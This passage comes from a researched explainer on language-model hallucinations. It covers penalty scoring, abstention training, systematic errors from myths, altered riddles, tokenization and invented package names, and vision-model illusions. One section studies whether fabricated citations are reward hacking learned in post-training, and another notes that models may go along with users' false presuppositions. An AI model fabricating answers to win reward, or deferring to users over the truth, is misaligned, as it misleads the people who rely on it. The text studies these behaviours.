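| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

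(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip: 2 is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.)

Exams such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT used penalties like these, and earlier hallucination tests did too. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, $t$. The best policy is then to answer whenever confidence exceeds $t$, whatever its value, so nobody has to agree on a single correct penalty. They call this policy behavioral calibration. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks rather than in separate honesty tests, because one test that rewards caution has little effect when many others penalize it.

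### Two models with the same accuracy

In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
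| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini, the older model, wins by two points, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, the newer model wins by a wide margin. But a model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat both models in the table, so on a hard enough test, penalties can favor a useless model.

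These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. But OpenAI did ship a model that declined half the questions on a well-known test when accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure to guess.

Models' ability to abstain is also why OpenAI considers hallucinations avoidable. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that, in principle, nothing prevents post-training from reducing the hallucination rate to zero. A model also does not have to be large to identify questions it cannot answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

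Abstaining leaves questions unanswered, and how much that matters depends on the questions. On birthdays the model has never seen, abstaining loses only one correct answer for every 364 errors it prevents. On questions where the model is 60% sure, a confidence threshold of 0.75 loses 60 correct answers for every 40 errors it prevents. Real models also misjudge which questions to skip. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined questions on which a model sometimes said "I don't know" and measured its accuracy when it did answer. Accuracy was often low, but the model was right more than half the time on some of these questions and nearly always right on a few.

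### Training a model to abstain

If the scoring account is right, changing the reward during training should change how much a model guesses. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TruthRL*. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With a right-or-wrong reward of +1 or −1, an abstention scores the same as an error, so training favors neither over the other. With a three-level reward (+1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong), an abstention scores higher than an error, so training favors abstaining over answering wrongly. The three-level reward is penalty scoring with a threshold of 0.5.

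For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions and without access to documents, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention and left the model with more errors than it started with. Compared with that reward, the three-level reward cut errors by about two thirds but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell by 10 points and errors fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. Each pair of runs began from the same model and differed in the reward, so this is good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards cause guessing, and the best support the incentive account has.

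Experiments from 2026 give more mixed evidence on how well a developer can control the result. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" gradually trades accuracy against fewer errors. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that the change can be more abrupt. In one experiment, they trained a small model on grade-school mathematics, with a reward of $r$ for a correct answer, $b$ for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. When $b$ was below 70% of $r$, answering earned more on average than declining, and no run collapsed into mostly declining. When $b$ was high enough, every run did, and the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems, so it must have declined many it could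 solve. By the arithmetic of penalties, a model should weigh each question separately, but here the outcome depended largely on the model's average success rate.

A fixed reward also trains a model to use a single confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and a pub-quiz player might want different thresholds from the same model. Training can instead put the threshold in the prompt and vary it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its models' errors on competition mathematics fell quickly as the threshold rose, reaching zero at a threshold of 1. However, a threshold of 1 requires certainty, and a model can meet it by never answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train on stated thresholds failed to produce different behavior at different thresholds,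 and proposes a method meant to fix this.

Stating the penalty without any such training does little. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on mathematics, medical and science questions. The prompt gave the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed abstention and asked the model to maximize its expected score. Penalties ranged from 1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained, and their error rates stayed flat as the penalty rose. This seems to conflict with the rewording tests, in which a plain instruction to admit uncertainty had a large effect. But those tests used different models and questions, and deciding whether a probability exceeds 99% is harder than admitting to having no idea. In any case, Kalai's proposal to print thresholds on benchmarks would probably do little until developers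 also train for them.

### Ignorance or incentive

A model may invent an answer because it doesn't know the right one or because training rewarded answering. Kalai and colleagues include both causes but do not measure how much each contributes. Naboulsi (2026) points this out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and tries to separate the two causes, using predictions registered in advance.

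The study gave 12 open models, at various stages of training, 900 requests for citations in law, science and medicine. Some requests concerned well-known publications, some concerned real but obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to retrieve the right citation for either the obscure or the impossible requests. If models fabricate only because they don't know the citation, they should behave about the same on both kinds, but if training has taught them to fabricate where doing so is rewarded, their fabrication rates should differ.

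The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models but not in the original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points, and the effect was larger than that of asking for a longer answer. These results fit the incentive account. However, the registered prediction that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting was not confirmed. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect if it existed. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear.

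Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause, but that a model trained to follow instructions could produce the same numbers simply by supplying citations when asked. On this view, deciding between the two explanations requires changing the reward during training. Wei and colleagues did that for short factual questions, and the model's guessing changed as predicted, but nobody seems to have done it for citations.

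A further claim is that developers reward guessing because leaderboards do. In their announcement, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and say only that evaluations encourage developers to build models that guess. That is plausible, but the evidence is a survey of how benchmarks assign points, not of how companies choose rewards. Human raters who prefer a helpful-sounding answer to an admission of ignorance would have the same effect without a leaderboard.

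### Confident errors on familiar questions

The errors discussed so far occur when a model lacks a fact and its uncertainty shows, or could show, in its probabilities. Kalai and Vempala said explicitly that their result covers only such errors. They found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to err on facts that appear many times in its training text, or on things that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. They put references to books and articles in the first group, because authors and indexes repeat them so often. Fabricated citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, therefore need some other explanation, such as the model being too small to store all of its training text.

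In the unseen birthday example, a systematic error makes the lower bound uninformative. Suppose the model puts all its probability on 3 July, which is wrong, instead of spreading it over 365 dates. Its error rate is 100%, but it now gives a probability of 1 to a text that never occurs in the training language, so $\delta = 1$ and the lower bound drops to just below zero. The theorem is consistent with this error but gives no reason to expect it. Across many questions, a calibrated model can still make some such errors if it is too cautious on other questions, but the theorem doesn't predict which errors it will make.

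Kalai and colleagues use the term "poor models" for a category of errors that more data would not fix. Their example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s that predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so across the two sentences the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Nobody can say in advance which distinctions a modern network will fail to make, so the category identifies a cause of errors but can't be used to predict them. The paper also lists falsehoods copied from the training text, but doesn't analyze them formally.

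Penalty scoring has the same limitation, since a model that is 97% sure of a wrong answer will still give it when the threshold for answering is 90%. In the model that *CalibraRL* examined, many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, and confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average.

Training for abstention should also have trouble reaching these errors, because GRPO updates a model using differences in reward within a group of sampled answers. If all eight answers in a group make the same false claim, all eight get −1, none scores above the average, and that question contributes nothing to the update. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula in which a question's contribution is proportional to $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the probability of one of two competing kinds of reply. If a model abstains on a question 30% of the time, this factor is 0.21. If it abstains once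 in a thousand attempts, the factor is about 0.001, so the contribution is about 200 times smaller for the same difference in reward. The model could still learn to abstain on such a question through training on other questions, whose updates change the same weights.

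## Why a model makes the same mistake every time

A model with no information about a person's birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, so its wrong answers vary. An error repeats only when something concentrates the probability on one wrong answer. Four causes can do this: a falsehood that is common in the training text, a familiar pattern that overrides a changed question, an encoding that hides what the question is about, and naming conventions that make one invented name much likelier than others. Models also make some confident errors on questions that they answer correctly when the surrounding text is different.

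### Falsehoods common in the training text

Suppose 70% of the training statements on some question repeat a popular myth and 30% give the correct answer. A model that learns to predict this text accurately also learns its errors, and gives the myth a probability of about 70%. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises that to 84%, and at temperature 0 the model repeats the myth every time.

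TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they had learned the myths better. But they did better than smaller models on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form.

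OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, and that the large improvement came after post-training. This fits the explanation, because pretraining teaches a model both the myth and the correction, and human raters then reward the correction.

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021 and have very probably entered the training text of current models, so a high score from one of them would be hard to interpret. Leading developers also seem to have mostly stopped publishing scores on it. TruthfulQA is now better evidence of how these errors arise than of how often current models make them. Experiments with synthetic training data, described in a later section, test the cause more directly.

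### A familiar question with one detail changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. But almost all the words are the same, and in the training text those words are usually followed by the answer about the horse, so a model will answer correctly only if the one changed word outweighs all the others.

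Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs like this one for *The Riddle Riddle*. They asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, at temperature 1 and with extended reasoning off. The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model used a trick or an unusual reading where a literal answer was enough. A hundred human participants did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% on them and 50.5% on the originals.

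To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to write the rest word for word. The table shows the results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals recited almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
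| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that remembering the original answer interferes with solving the altered riddle. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same share of riddles, and Gemini solved more than twice as many altered ones, so a model can evidently memorize a riddle and still respond to the change.

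Thirty pairs is a small set, and a few of the altered questions are still odd. One asks whether you can spell "that" without any Ts, and the expected answer is no. The averages don't show how often a model gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs. Because no model used extended reasoning, the results may overstate the problem for people who turn it on.

GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added reciprocals when a physics question asked for a plain sum. This error may have a similar cause, though nobody seems to have traced it. Vision-language models can make a comparable mistake when an image contradicts what they have memorized, as discussed in the comparison with perceptual illusions.

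### Letters hidden inside tokens

A model's input is a list of numbers, one for each token. Developers choose tokens based on how often sequences of letters occur, because fewer tokens mean less computation, as *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains. GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers that don't show the letters in the word.

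To count the Rs, the model has to have learned how many each token contains, and then add them up:

| Token | st | raw | berry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Rs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), language models confidently miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" until recently. If a model has learned the wrong number of Rs for the token "berry", it will tend to get the same wrong total on every run, because the tokenizer splits the word the same way each time.

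*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, counting all the letters in a word, on open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Without reasoning, the models were right 97.7% of the time on English words that form a single token, but 46.2% of the time on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. For example, Gemma 4 31B received "undeclared" as the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted 11 letters instead of 10.

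Single-token words were the easiest, even though the model can't see their letters. A model can apparently learn the length of a common token, but has more trouble when it must combine several. However, words with more tokens are usually longer, so word length could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Comparing the English words with random strings of the same length controls for this. Random strings break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English. If token size matters, random strings should be easier even though they are unfamiliar. Of 197 comparisons across the benchmark's six tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. This supports the tokenization explanation, but most comparisons showed no clear difference.

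*CharBench* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that tokenization is the main problem. In its counting tasks, accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens, so "strawberry" may be hard partly because it has three Rs.

Newer models can avoid the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time, as DeepSeek-R1 did with "DEEPSEEK". Each letter then becomes a separate token that the model can count. Even without this step, larger models count letters more accurately. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights reached 70%, 88% and 96% accuracy, respectively.

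Reasoning doesn't always help with letters, though. When Qwen3.6 27B had to say whether a string was a palindrome, again with four worked examples, turning reasoning on lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. With no examples, reasoning raised its accuracy slightly. All the models did very badly at finding the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, and the best got only 6.75% right. Larni and colleagues ran every test at temperature 0, so their figures measure accuracy, not how reliably an error repeats.

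### Invented names that recur

Programmers often install packages (bundles of ready-made code) by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it.

Such a name may recur even if it has no source in the training text, because package names follow conventions. Many Python package names, for instance, consist of "py" followed by the name of the service the package works with. A model can combine such parts into a plausible name, and for a given request one combination may be far more likely than the rest.

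Some invented package names are real names from another programming language. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting center. The model listed some valid packages along with "ecmwfr", which the paper lists as nonexistent. A package called ecmwfr does exist, but it is for R, not Python.

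The best figures on repetition come from a study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024, which Churilov (2026) partly replicated in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. In the original study, 19.7% of the 2.23 million software packages that the models recommended did not exist. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of the runs for 39%.

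If every name had the same 50% chance of recurring in each run, a given name would appear in all ten runs only 0.1% of the time. The results therefore suggest a mix of systematic errors, which are names the model is very likely to produce for that prompt, and random errors, which are names it produced through an unlikely draw.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also suggests that chance plays a limited role in these errors. Averaged over the models tested, always taking the most likely token reduced the share of Python packages that were invented only from 24.7% to 19.3%.

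Churilov ran the original study's prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The original averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so open models seem to have caught up, though the new test included only one. The lowest rate hardly changed, from 3.59% in the original study to 3.63%. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the replication doesn't show whether the 43% figure still holds.

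All five models invented the same 104 package names, which together came up 2,699 times. Churilov suggests that this happens because some tutorials call a package by an informal name and because models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the web framework Ember has components with names like "@ember/service" that look like separate packages but come only as part of the main one. In such cases the invented name has a real source, which the model misapplies.

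An earlier version of Churilov's paper listed 127 shared names. The list later shrank, largely because 26 of them had come from correct code that loads a package under a different name from the one used to install it. A similar problem probably affects *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which covers Rust packages. It reports that 22% of the package names in generated code did not exist, and that model size and temperature made little difference.

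But five of the ten most common "invented" names in that study, including "thashset" and "tu32", are ordinary Rust type names with a "t" in front. The "t" looks like a tab character that the researchers' program misread. The paper also attributes 45% of the errors to models treating parts of Rust's standard library as outside packages. If the program wrongly flagged some correct uses of that library, this could explain why larger models seemed no better.

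A user can also introduce the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with prompts that asked for code using a package that doesn't exist. Ten of the twelve such prompts for npm misled at least 16 of the models. The models were about seven times more likely to accept a correctly spelled fictional package than a misspelled real one.

It can be hard to assign an error to one cause. A model that wrongly says there is a seahorse emoji may be generalizing from the fish, dolphin and octopus emoji, or it may have learned the falsehood from people online who claim to remember a seahorse one.

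### Errors on facts the model knows

When asked directly, three of the four models in the original package study could tell real package names from their own invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. So a model can recommend a nonexistent package and, in a separate conversation, correctly identify it as invented.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors of this kind in open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They asked each factual question six times in a plain format, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5, and counted the fact as known only if all six answers matched the answer key.

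Then they asked the known questions again, unchanged but with different text around them. In one framing, a child asks for help with a school project. The other contains a few spelling mistakes and describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass.

Some answers became wrong. For example, Mistral 7B Instruct had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but in the child's framing it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 99%. The book is presumably associated much more strongly with its author than with its publisher, so this error resembles the errors on the altered riddles.

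The researchers used token probability, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy to distinguish confident errors from hesitant ones. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold.

They also checked whether the two framings produced confident errors on the same questions, measuring overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the overlap was 27% when confidence was measured by token probability, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. If each framing had produced 100 confident errors, about 43 would have been on the same questions, compared with about 7 by chance.

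This shows that the confident errors aren't random. But the *least* confident errors also overlapped, by 18%. Some questions apparently produce high confidence in both framings and others low confidence in both, which would explain much of the gap between 27% and 4%. Still, confident errors overlapped more than the least confident ones in every model and question set.

At least two of the six examples of confident errors in the paper are defensible answers. One question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The answer key lists June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Another asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The key lists "biodiversity", but the model's answer, "species richness", is the more precise term. Six examples are too few to estimate how often defensible answers are marked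 wrong, but the true share of confident errors could be lower than the reported one.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tried a wider range of framings, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The models got 3% to 14% of known facts wrong. After a prompt asking for truthful and meticulously accurate responses, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of the three in the knowledge check, so the framing may not explain every error. With the ordinary-sounding prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

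The follow-up also tests whether the right answer was still available inside the model, using a method called steering. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over correct answers to get $F$ and over wrong answers to get $H$. While the model answered a new question, they shifted its hidden state $E$ toward the correct answers:

$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. This adds no outside information about the question. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the claim that the model had the right answer in the first group and failed to use it.

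Even among facts that two models both knew, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%. A falsehood in shared training text would presumably affect both models, so it can't explain most of these errors. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, such errors are semantic illusions, because the model answers correctly under at least one other prompt.

### Which causes have a remedy

Letter-counting errors have the clearest remedy. A model can spell the word out or run a short program that counts the letters. Models that read individual characters or bytes also do better on such tasks, but they are not widely used.

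More training text makes a model less likely to repeat a common myth only if it raises the ratio of corrections to repetitions. If a developer doubles the text but 70% of the statements about the myth still repeat it, the model will still favor it. Filtering the text or rewarding correct answers in post-training can shift the model toward the correction, but mainly for myths the developer knows about.

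Better reasoning may fix many errors on altered questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can largely avoid them even without extended reasoning. Nobody seems to have shown why it avoids them. Fascendini and colleagues suggest training models on altered riddles, but it is unclear whether that would help with anything other than riddles.

Newer models haven't improved on the lowest rate of invented package names from 2024. A program can compare each name with the registry, and *PackMonitor* (2026) does this kind of check while the model is writing. This works because a complete list of real packages exists, but most facts have no such list. Checking also doesn't change the model's underlying tendency to generate the invented name.

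Confident errors on facts the model knows have no established fix. Steering corrected only about a fifth of errors on known facts, and methods that abstain when certainty is low miss the confident ones. In the follow-up, a probe trained on extra examples of confident errors caught only 1 to 5 percentage points more of them than existing methods did. Rephrasing the request may produce the right answer, but a user who sees one confident reply has no reason to try that.

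## The comparison with perceptual illusions

Some models recommend a software package that doesn't exist but, in a separate conversation, correctly identify the name as invented. Optical illusions are similar in that they persist no matter how much the viewer knows about them. If systematic errors in language models worked the same way, telling a model the right answer would not help.

### Lines that still look unequal

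In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one that ends in inverted arrowheads looks longer than the one that ends in ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer after a viewer has measured both lines and found them equal.

Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, uses such cases to argue that early vision, the part that works out the shapes and surfaces in a scene, is "cognitively impenetrable". A process is cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals can change its output in a way that makes sense given those beliefs and goals. Solving a crossword is penetrable, since new information about a clue changes the answer accordingly. On this account, knowledge can affect seeing only by directing attention before early vision operates or by helping to identify the result afterward, as when someone recognizes a figure as Ms Jones.

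Early vision can still seem intelligent because it has built-in assumptions about light and geometry, which Pylyshyn calls natural constraints. But it applies them regardless of what the viewer believes.

An older school, the New Look of the psychologist Jerome Bruner, held that expectations and needs shape perception at every stage. In its experiments, poor children judged coins to be larger than richer children did, and people took longer to recognize a black ace of hearts than a normal card. Pylyshyn accepts many such findings but attributes the effects to attention or recognition. A reply in the same journal, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, and that most knowledge-based theories are about something else.

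Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, defend a broader claim that also covers conscious seeing. They count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of thought on sight, for example that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, and argue that a few recurring flaws explain them all. On the opposing side, they quote the philosopher Andy Clark as denying "any real distinction between perception and belief". The journal lists 34 commentaries on the paper, so the question is far from settled.

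The disagreement is mostly about how much of perception is impenetrable. As Pylyshyn notes, even Bruner remarked that perception resists rational influence, and nobody in the debate claims that measuring the lines with a ruler makes the Müller-Lyer illusion disappear. Pylyshyn's criterion suggests testing a language model by giving it the relevant information and seeing whether its answer changes accordingly.

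### A question with the wrong name in it

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that in the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, people gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3% of such questions despite having the relevant knowledge.

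The leading explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares only some of the question with memory and misses the error because Moses is similar enough to Noah. The effect disappears when the question names Nixon instead. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives another example, in which people often miss the mistake when a question calls Snoopy a cat but are more likely to notice it when the question calls him a mouse.

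Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the error and answer anyway out of politeness. Every question included a "can't say" option, and they warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. In the first experiment, 98 students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Some students may not have known the facts, since a separate group could supply the right name or term only 70% of the time. Later experiments let people win or lose money on their answers, which reduced the effect only slightly.

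Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, but it is much less persistent than the Müller-Lyer illusion. When Erickson and Mattson rephrased the question as a true-or-false statement beginning with "Moses", the error rate fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. A person who has just heard that it was Noah will presumably not answer "two" again a minute later.

Language models have made errors of this type too. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models with questions such as where whales have their gills, and with puzzles that people often answer quickly and wrongly. The biases "disappeared in GPT-4", according to the rest of the title.

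False assumptions in questions remain a problem for some newer models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested questions that presupposed false or partly false claims, with five levels of presupposition strength. From the lowest level to the highest, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 16% with reasoning off and from 79% to 30% at medium reasoning effort. The accuracy of Qwen3 32B with reasoning fell less, from 79% to 53%. These models may be overlooking the false assumption, as people do in the Moses illusion, or they may be going along with the user.

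### Telling a model the truth about a picture

The closest test of the Müller-Lyer comparison is by Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. It uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Famous illusions appear all over the internet together with their explanations, so a model that says "the top line looks longer" may only be repeating what people write about the figure. To make this less likely, Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classic illusions in three versions:

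- the normal illusion;
- a reversed one, in which the parts that cause the illusion favor the other answer (for lines, the arrowheads change places) or the figure takes another form;
- a control without those parts.

Two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered questions about each image at eight levels, which Watanabe calls rungs. For the Müller-Lyer lines they were:

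| Rung | Prompt |
|---|---|
| −1 | States that the line that should look shorter is slightly longer, then asks which looks longer |
| 0 | Asks which line looks longer |
| 1 | Warns against being fooled by appearances, then asks the same |
| 2 | Asks which line is actually longer |
| 3 | Says that the figure is an illusion, then asks which line looks longer |
| 4 | Says that it is an illusion of length, then asks the same |
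| 5 | Names the illusion, then asks the same |
| 6 | States that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer |

Each rung had three wordings. At temperature 1, each model answered every prompt 16 times with extended thinking off and 16 times with it on, giving 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per setting and 460,800 in total.

| Setting | Illusion answer when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answer after being told the truth | Side answers that follow the illusion, after the truth |
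|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 55% |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 77% |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 81% |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 85% |

Three of the four settings almost never gave the illusion answer when the question was about the physical fact. When the question was about how the picture looks, all four usually gave it, even if the same prompt had just stated the truth. Naming the illusion did not reduce these answers to questions about appearance; only the warning did.

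The last column corrects for a weakness in the wording. "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites a model to pick a side, and a model that always says "top" would match the illusion half the time. Watanabe therefore took only the answers that named a side and computed

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}} + n_{\text{other side}}}$$

over the normal and reversed images together. A fixed preference for one side gives 50%. (The paper doesn't state the average for Sonnet without thinking, so the 81% comes from its results for single illusions.) Haiku without thinking was close to chance, so its 71% says little about the pictures. Sonnet's side answers on the Müller-Lyer figure followed the arrowheads every time.

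Sonnet's responses to the false statement at the lowest rung also suggest that the picture matters. Its side answers agreed with the statement about 84% of the time on control images, but on illusion images they mostly chose the illusion side, which contradicted the statement.

These results closely resemble cognitive impenetrability, but Watanabe cautions that the models may instead have learned how people describe such figures. Reversing the arrowheads doesn't rule this out. A model could detect which line has the back-to-front arrowheads, apply a rule from its training text that such lines look longer, and give the expected answer for both versions without ever representing the line as longer. The study also tested only two models from one developer, and no people.

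These answers are also hard to count as persistent errors because someone who has measured the lines would still truthfully say that one looks longer. The models gave the illusion answer when asked about appearance and mostly gave the correct answer when asked about fact, much as a well-informed person would.

### Recognizing the figure instead of looking at it

For five of the 25 illusions, models reported the effect even in Watanabe's control images, which have the cause of the illusion removed. Two of these illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, are still pictures that seem to move. The models said that the control versions, which should look still, moved or shimmered in at least 94% of cases. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the control version of the Kanizsa figure, where no triangle should appear, than in the real one. The models were apparently recognizing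 the figure and giving the answer that usually goes with it.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, found the same tendency in earlier models. Ullman took ten illusions and changed each so that nothing about it was deceptive. For example, the Müller-Lyer lines had plainly different lengths, and a picture of an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these images as illusions, and did so in all or nearly all cases when "In the following visual illusion" was added to the prompt. They even reported illusions in some of the simple control images.

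In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked people and models both how a figure looks and how it really is. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o with a plain prompt got both answers right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people, who often misjudged the figure's actual features. The researchers then took the illusions on which each had got both answers right and showed "fake" versions, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. People got both answers right every time, GPT-4o did so 14% of the time, and Claude 3.5 never did. In most of their failures, the models correctly said that one circle looked bigger but wrongly said that the two were the same size.

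So the better score on genuine illusions came at least partly from memory. "They are actually equal" is the correct answer for almost every size illusion in a textbook, and a model that has learned this answer will seem more perceptive than a person until the picture is changed so that the sizes really differ.

*VI-Probe*, a test by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measures how strong this effect is. The researchers altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, for instance by making two equal circles really differ in size. They asked two opposite questions about each image (are the targets the same, are they different) and counted it as correct only if the model got both right. They also made control versions of the classic and altered images without the parts that cause the illusion. A selection of the 15 models they tested:

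| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Control, classic | Control, altered | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
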